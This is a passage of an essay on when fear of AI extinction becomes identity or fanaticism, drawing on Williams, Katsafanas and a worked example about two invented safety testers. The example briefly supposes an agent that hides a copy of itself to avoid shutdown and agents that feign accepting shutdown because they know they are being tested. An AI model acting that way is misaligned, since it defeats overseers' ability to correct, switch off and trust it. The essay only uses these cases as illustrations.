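It is too early to say whether concern about AI is more dangerous than these causes. One alleged attempt at murder among 100,000 committed believers would be a rate of 10 per million, which looks high compared with the rate for abortion. Among 10 million people who tell a pollster that they fear extinction, the rate would be 0.1 per million. Both totals are invented, and a single case can't settle which group is the better comparison. The killings that investigators link to the Zizians wouldn't help settle it, because none of the victims worked on AI.

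More attacks are likely if the concern keeps spreading, even if believers don't become more violent on average. If one in a million believers tries to kill someone, 50 million believers would make about 50 attempts.

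## How to tell serious concern from identity

Strong feelings, a high estimate of the risk and a life's work on the problem are poor signs that someone's fear of AI has become part of their identity. Nobody calls a cancer researcher's work a cult, even though she may hate the disease, feel almost sure that a tumour will kill her patient, and spend forty years studying one protein.

Strange conclusions are also an unreliable sign that a concern is really an identity, even though most cancer researchers don't reach them. In the early 1980s, doctors mostly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, blamed bacteria. He drank a culture of them, developed an inflamed stomach, and later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the bacteria.

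People have also used the word "fanatic" against those who were right. In 1836, John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that the campaign against slavery was a war of religious and political fanaticism (Katsafanas, 2019, *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*). William Wilberforce had already answered that charge by saying that if feeling for the suffering of others made him a fanatic, he was "one of the most incurable fanatics ever permitted to be at large".

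### Projects that give a life its point

Graham's advice to keep your identity small assumes that people can do without most of what is in it. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams gives a reason to doubt this. He thought some desires give a person a reason to go on living at all, and called these "ground projects". According to *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a ground project gives a person's life meaning and may conflict radically with morality. It needn't be selfish, and may even require self-sacrifice.

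Preventing human extinction could easily be a ground project. If it is, telling a researcher to take it out of her identity amounts to telling her to give up her reason for living. Williams would also have disliked the idea that a good person switches causes as soon as another is estimated to do more good. He objected that impartial moral theories require people to abandon the projects that give their lives meaning, as The New York Review of Books explains.

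But this project, unlike a composer's wish to write symphonies, depends on a disputed claim about the world, so the researcher has a motive to believe in the danger whether or not it is real.

Williams gives us a reason to reject a very small identity, but no reason to run that risk by building a large one on a forecast. In a passage reproduced in *Category Archives*, a collection of quotations, he says that the concerns that propel people may be fairly everyday. A woman with children, a choir and a job in AI safety could find out that the job was unnecessary and still have plenty to live for.

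### What grit allows

In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) defend a habit that Graham would probably count as a bias. They think willpower only partly explains why some people persevere after setbacks that make others quit. A PhD student who gives up after several rejections may have done so because she took them as evidence that she will fail, not because she yielded to temptation. People who persevere tend to treat the same evidence differently.

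This can be rational, they argue, because evidence about a distant goal rarely forces a single conclusion. Reasonable people can need different amounts of evidence to change their minds, and within that range someone may use a standard that suits her aims. A student who hasn't chosen a subject might rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has committed to physics, one bad exam shouldn't make her leave, because someone who despairs at every setback will never finish anything hard. An observer with no stake in her career doesn't have that reason to wait for more evidence.

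The allowance is limited. She must still take each setback into account, keep count of them and adjust her plans, and she should lower her confidence sharply if they mount up. Good news should also change her confidence less, which protects her from overconfidence. Commitment also can't make it reasonable to expect success at a hopeless goal. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes can't reasonably expect a world-class running career, however firmly she resolves to have one.

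Morton and Paul's argument is about a person's belief that she will succeed, so it doesn't cover an AI safety worker's belief that AI is dangerous. A mountain rescue team that has spent a day looking for two missing climbers and found nothing may reasonably stay hopeful of finding them. But if someone at the climbers' hotel calls to say that they are in the bar, the team should believe it as readily as anyone else would.

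So a researcher whose method for detecting deception has failed twice may go on thinking that it can work. But if a good study suggests that AI systems rarely deceive anyone, she is no more entitled to doubt it than anyone else is. Believing the study might also make her quit, but Morton and Paul exclude people who leave because they no longer value the goal. Quitting because the work is no longer needed doesn't show a lack of grit, as when a rescuer goes home after the missing climbers turn up.

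A p(doom) combines the two beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI will be deadly unless people find a way to control it, and a 50 percent chance that they won't find one. Her p(doom) is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Grit could reasonably make her slower to change the 50 percent, but not the 40 percent. Even then, it should slow her only slightly, because her own project is a small part of everyone's efforts.

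*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul's account makes it hard to reconcile how people deliberate before and after they commit to a goal. Someone who joins a safety laboratory on Monday has the same evidence about AI as she had on Friday. Morton and Paul can reply that the higher threshold applies only to new evidence, so joining shouldn't change her opinions.

The remark that people rarely choose these thresholds deliberately raises a harder problem for anyone in AI safety. Because the thresholds work as habits, a researcher who has taught herself to shrug off failed experiments may start to shrug off reassuring ones without noticing, and Graham's warning still applies to her.

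### Devotion and fanaticism

Enlightenment philosophers such as Locke and Kant thought that a fanatic clings to an ideal, refuses to examine it, and claims it has some authority beyond reason. Katsafanas calls such a person a "true believer" and points out that many true believers are harmless. A Buddhist sage, for example, may fit the description and harm no one.

In Katsafanas's account, a true believer becomes a fanatic when four features reinforce one another. He holds a value sacred, so he won't question it or trade it off against anything else. He needs to hold it sacred to keep a stable sense of self. He feels that the value loses standing when other people reject it. And he identifies with a group that shares the value, so he comes to see outsiders as enemies rather than people to reason with. Katsafanas thinks these features make violence more likely but don't guarantee it.

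These are mostly features of how someone holds a value, whereas p(doom) is an estimate. Someone can consider human survival sacred and still keep an open mind about what threatens it, just as a Catholic who thinks human life is sacred can change her mind about whether a mushroom is poisonous.

Katsafanas also doesn't think that people become fanatics just by building their identity on something. Part of his own identity rests on his profession and his marriage, but he can admit that he might have become a doctor or married someone else. Similarly, if an AI researcher can say that with different friends at university she would probably be working on malaria, and then go back to work untroubled, she doesn't seem to need to believe in the danger to keep her sense of self intact.

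His account of how a value becomes fragile is especially useful for judging campaigners. He imagines Genevieve, who wants other people to care about the environment because she can't preserve it alone, and he doesn't consider that fanatical. He contrasts her with Arthur, who opposes same-sex marriage because he feels it makes traditional marriages less sacred, even though he doesn't expect it to reduce their number. People who campaign for a treaty on AI resemble Genevieve, since a treaty needs many governments. Someone who feels diminished whenever a stranger with no influence on policy calls AI harmless is more like Arthur.

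Katsafanas's main example of a fanatic is Charles Freeman, a nineteenth-century farmer and mail carrier in Massachusetts. Freeman killed his daughter because he believed God required it, and he expected her to rise on the third day. When she didn't, he calmly said that nobody knew how long a scriptural day was. Katsafanas notes that the fault was confined, and that Freeman otherwise seemed collected and argued rather cleverly. Being sensible about everything else, or very good at mathematics, is therefore weak evidence that someone is sensible about AI.

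Some people want a cause before they find one. Katsafanas (2022), in *Philosophy of Devotion*, describes Vincent Emanuele, a former Marine who had come to think the Iraq war was futile. In 2016 he joined the protests against an oil pipeline at Standing Rock, North Dakota, and said, "You might as well die for something that means something." A person could become concerned about AI risk in the same way, and a history of several all-consuming causes would be a hint that she had. It wouldn't show that she was wrong about the risk, just as a protester's wish for a cause doesn't affect whether a pipeline threatens a water supply.

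Katsafanas thinks devotion can be reasonable and that without it people risk "normative dissipation", in which all their commitments grow feeble, according to Boston University's *Professor Paul Katsafanas Announces Publication of New Book “Philosophy of Devotion”*. This is nearly the opposite of Graham's advice. Tanesini goes further in defending commitment, arguing that even fanaticism isn't necessarily a failure of rationality. *What’s so bad about fanaticism?* (Katsafanas, 2024) describes a long debate about whether fanaticism can be good.

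We also have to distinguish fanatical individuals from fanatical groups. In *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment*, Katsafanas argues that a group is fanatical only if it has features that promote fanaticism in individuals. One fanatic at a safety laboratory wouldn't make the laboratory fanatical, but training recruits to despise outsiders might.

Someone who accepts all this can devote her life to protecting people from AI, as long as she doesn't make the forecast itself part of her identity. Graham would doubt that she can avoid that. The experiments on biased reasoning suggest he exaggerates, but her salary and standing depend on the forecast, so it is worth checking whether she has kept it out of her identity.

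### Six tests

No single test can settle this, and a good one should at least be fair to the cancer researcher.

**Can she say what would change her mind?** A forecast should make some events less likely than others, so some events should count against it. A good answer names something that could happen within a year or two and says how far it would move her estimate. But people can memorize a good answer, or name something that will never happen, such as a mathematical proof that all AI is safe. Some honest people can't answer because their view, like an experienced nurse's feeling that a patient is getting worse, rests on dozens of small considerations. Following Van Leeuwen's criteria, one could look at what she did the last time evidence went against her.

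One test is whether someone looks as hard for flaws in bad news about AI risk as she does in good news of the same quality. Anyone who wants people to survive has a reason to be pleased when a study finds that AI is safer than she thought. If her first feeling is irritation, her identity may depend on the danger. Suspicion alone doesn't show this, since cancer researchers are also suspicious of miracle cures, having seen many fail and knowing that patients who believe in one may stop their treatment. Mixed feelings don't count against her either. A soldier can be delighted that a war is over and have no idea what to do next.

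**Can she state the opposing case so that the people who hold it accept her version?** Caplan, the economist who bet against Yudkowsky, calls this an ideological Turing test, in which judges try to tell her account from a real sceptic's. Someone who thinks all sceptics are bribed or stupid will usually fail. But the participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study could summarise each other's arguments well and still barely changed their views. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because people can argue a case well without believing it, as barristers do.

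**Does she judge her allies' bad arguments as harshly as her opponents'?** The quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether she likes the conclusion. One way to check is to see whether she applies the same reasoning to her own side. If she says nobody should trust an AI executive about safety because he profits from AI, she should also ask what a safety researcher would lose if people stopped worrying. This test can mislead because people rarely see everything she says. She may correct her friends in private but keep quiet in public to avoid helping their opponents. Some people also attack their own side mainly to look independent.

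**Do unrelated opinions come bundled with the concern?** Evidence about AI has no bearing on whether to freeze one's body after death, eat meat or live in a group house. If half the population held each of three unrelated opinions, we would expect one person in eight to hold all three. When nearly everyone in a group does, they have probably picked up some of them from one another, though they may instead share an age, a city or a way of reasoning that led them to all three separately. It is stronger evidence of copying if a newcomer adopts the other opinions soon after joining, without coming across any new argument for them.

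**Could she leave and keep her friends and her income?** If not, she would lose a lot by changing her mind, which gives her a reason to avoid it. But the test can't show whether that reason has influenced what she believes. The cancer researcher would fail, because forty years of work on one protein don't qualify her for much else. An heir with no job and no friends in the field would pass and could still be a fanatic.

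### The same tests for someone who dismisses the risk

Suppose a newspaper columnist has written for years that extinction from AI is science fiction. If he truly believes the risk is exactly zero, he fails the test of what would change his mind, because no evidence could. Bayes' theorem multiplies his starting odds by the strength of the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. If he puts the risk at 0.1 percent, he may look as rigid as Yudkowsky does at 99.5 percent, since evidence three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one should raise his estimate only to about 0.3 percent.

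Reassuring studies suit the columnist, so we would learn more from how he responds to alarming news, such as the reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. This is a harder test for him than good news is for the worrier. Her pride gives her a reason to resist good news, but she also wants people to survive. He has no competing motive to accept bad news, because he wants both to live and to have been right.

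A serious sceptic should be able to explain the case for worry without mentioning robots from films, and should object when other sceptics argue badly. Some say, for example, that AI can't be dangerous because it only predicts the next word, but a virus only copies itself and can still kill people. Scepticism may also be partly a matter of identity when it comes with a set of opinions about billionaires, copyright and data centres, which depend on quite different evidence.

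He might lose as much by leaving as she would. His readers may pay for scepticism, and his editor may have hired him to provide it. An engineer with shares in an AI company has more money at stake, because evidence that the product could kill everyone might lead to regulation that lowers the shares' value.

### Two people at 20 percent

Maya and Tom are invented people who test AI systems for the same safety organisation. They earn the same salary, and each begins the year with a p(doom) of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Maya plays the viola in an amateur orchestra. Tom lives with three colleagues and is writing a book about why AI will probably kill us.

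Four pieces of evidence arrive during the year, two reassuring and two alarming. The table gives the factor by which each should multiply the odds of doom for someone with their background. I chose the factors to cancel out.

| Month | What happens | Change in the odds | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | A new training method makes models more honest | × 1/2 | 11% | 20% |
| June | An agent hides a copy of itself to avoid being switched off | × 3 | 27% | 43% |
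| September | Agents accept being switched off in a large trial at several companies | × 1/3 | 11% | 43% |
| December | The method from March fails on larger models | × 2 | 20% | 60% |

In March, Tom notices that the study was small and dismisses it. Maya notices this too, but she still counts it as some evidence. In June, when the agent hides a copy of itself, Tom accepts the story within minutes, although it is a single case and nobody has yet ruled out that an engineer's careless instruction caused it. Maya asks about the instruction, gets a satisfactory answer, and raises her estimate.

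Maya and Tom differ most clearly in September. In August, both said they would be reassured if the agents in the trial accepted being switched off. When the agents do, Maya is relieved and slightly lost, and she asks her manager whether their team is still needed. Tom says the agents were only pretending because they knew it was a test. He may be right, but if he expected that in August, he should have said then that he would learn little from a good result.

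A colleague lowers her estimate of the risk to 5 percent and leaves to work on pandemics. Maya invites her to dinner and asks what persuaded her. Tom tells his housemates that she never really understood the argument.

They behave identically in some ways. A tool they built together to detect hidden goals fails its trial in May, and both keep working on it, as Morton and Paul would allow. They also work equally long hours and are equally frightened in June, so anyone looking for devotion would find the same amount in both.

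Each of Tom's objections is reasonable taken alone, so he sincerely thinks he is following the evidence. The problem is that he accepted both alarming results and rejected both reassuring ones. Even this pattern could be chance, because he would produce it one time in 16 if he decided on each of the four results by tossing a coin. The pattern is reason enough for him to suspect himself of bias, but it is too weak for anyone else to conclude that he is biased.

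His 60 percent doesn't prove he reasoned badly either, because someone could reach it honestly by giving the alarming results more weight than Maya did. A third colleague who had ignored all the evidence would finish the year at 20 percent, just like Maya, so asking people for their p(doom) in December would make the two look equally thoughtful.

### Keeping the two apart

Tom would have found it harder to fool himself if he had written down in August what he expected. Maya did, so in September she could check her note to see what her new estimate should be. She had given a 74 percent chance that the agents would accept being switched off, which would lower her estimate from 27 to 11 percent, and a 26 percent chance that they wouldn't, which would raise it to 72 percent.

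People can score the smaller predictions that lead up to extinction, though not the prediction of extinction itself. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Maya gave 74 percent to something that happened, so her score is (0.74 − 1)², or about 0.07. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. One score means little, but after fifty she would have some idea whether she tends to expect the worst. She would have to choose the questions before she knew which ones she would score well on, and ideally let a sceptic choose half of them.

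Friends outside the field make it easier for Maya to change her mind. Her orchestra will want a viola player next week whatever her p(doom) is. That benefit disappears if she treats the other players as people to convert, and friends who all sell AI software would only push her toward the opposite view. Savings help too, because someone with six months' rent in the bank and a skill that other employers want can more easily conclude that her job is unnecessary.

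The last practice is to describe beliefs instead of kinds of people. A looser version allows labels as long as people settle their views on each question first and use the label only as a summary. But labels tend to pick up beliefs and habits that weren't part of the original summary. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The Eagles beat the Rattlers at baseball, decided that the Rattlers had lost because they swore so much, and agreed to give up swearing.

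Putting a date on the belief helps too. If Maya says "In June I put the risk at 27 percent", people will be less surprised if she gives a different number in September.
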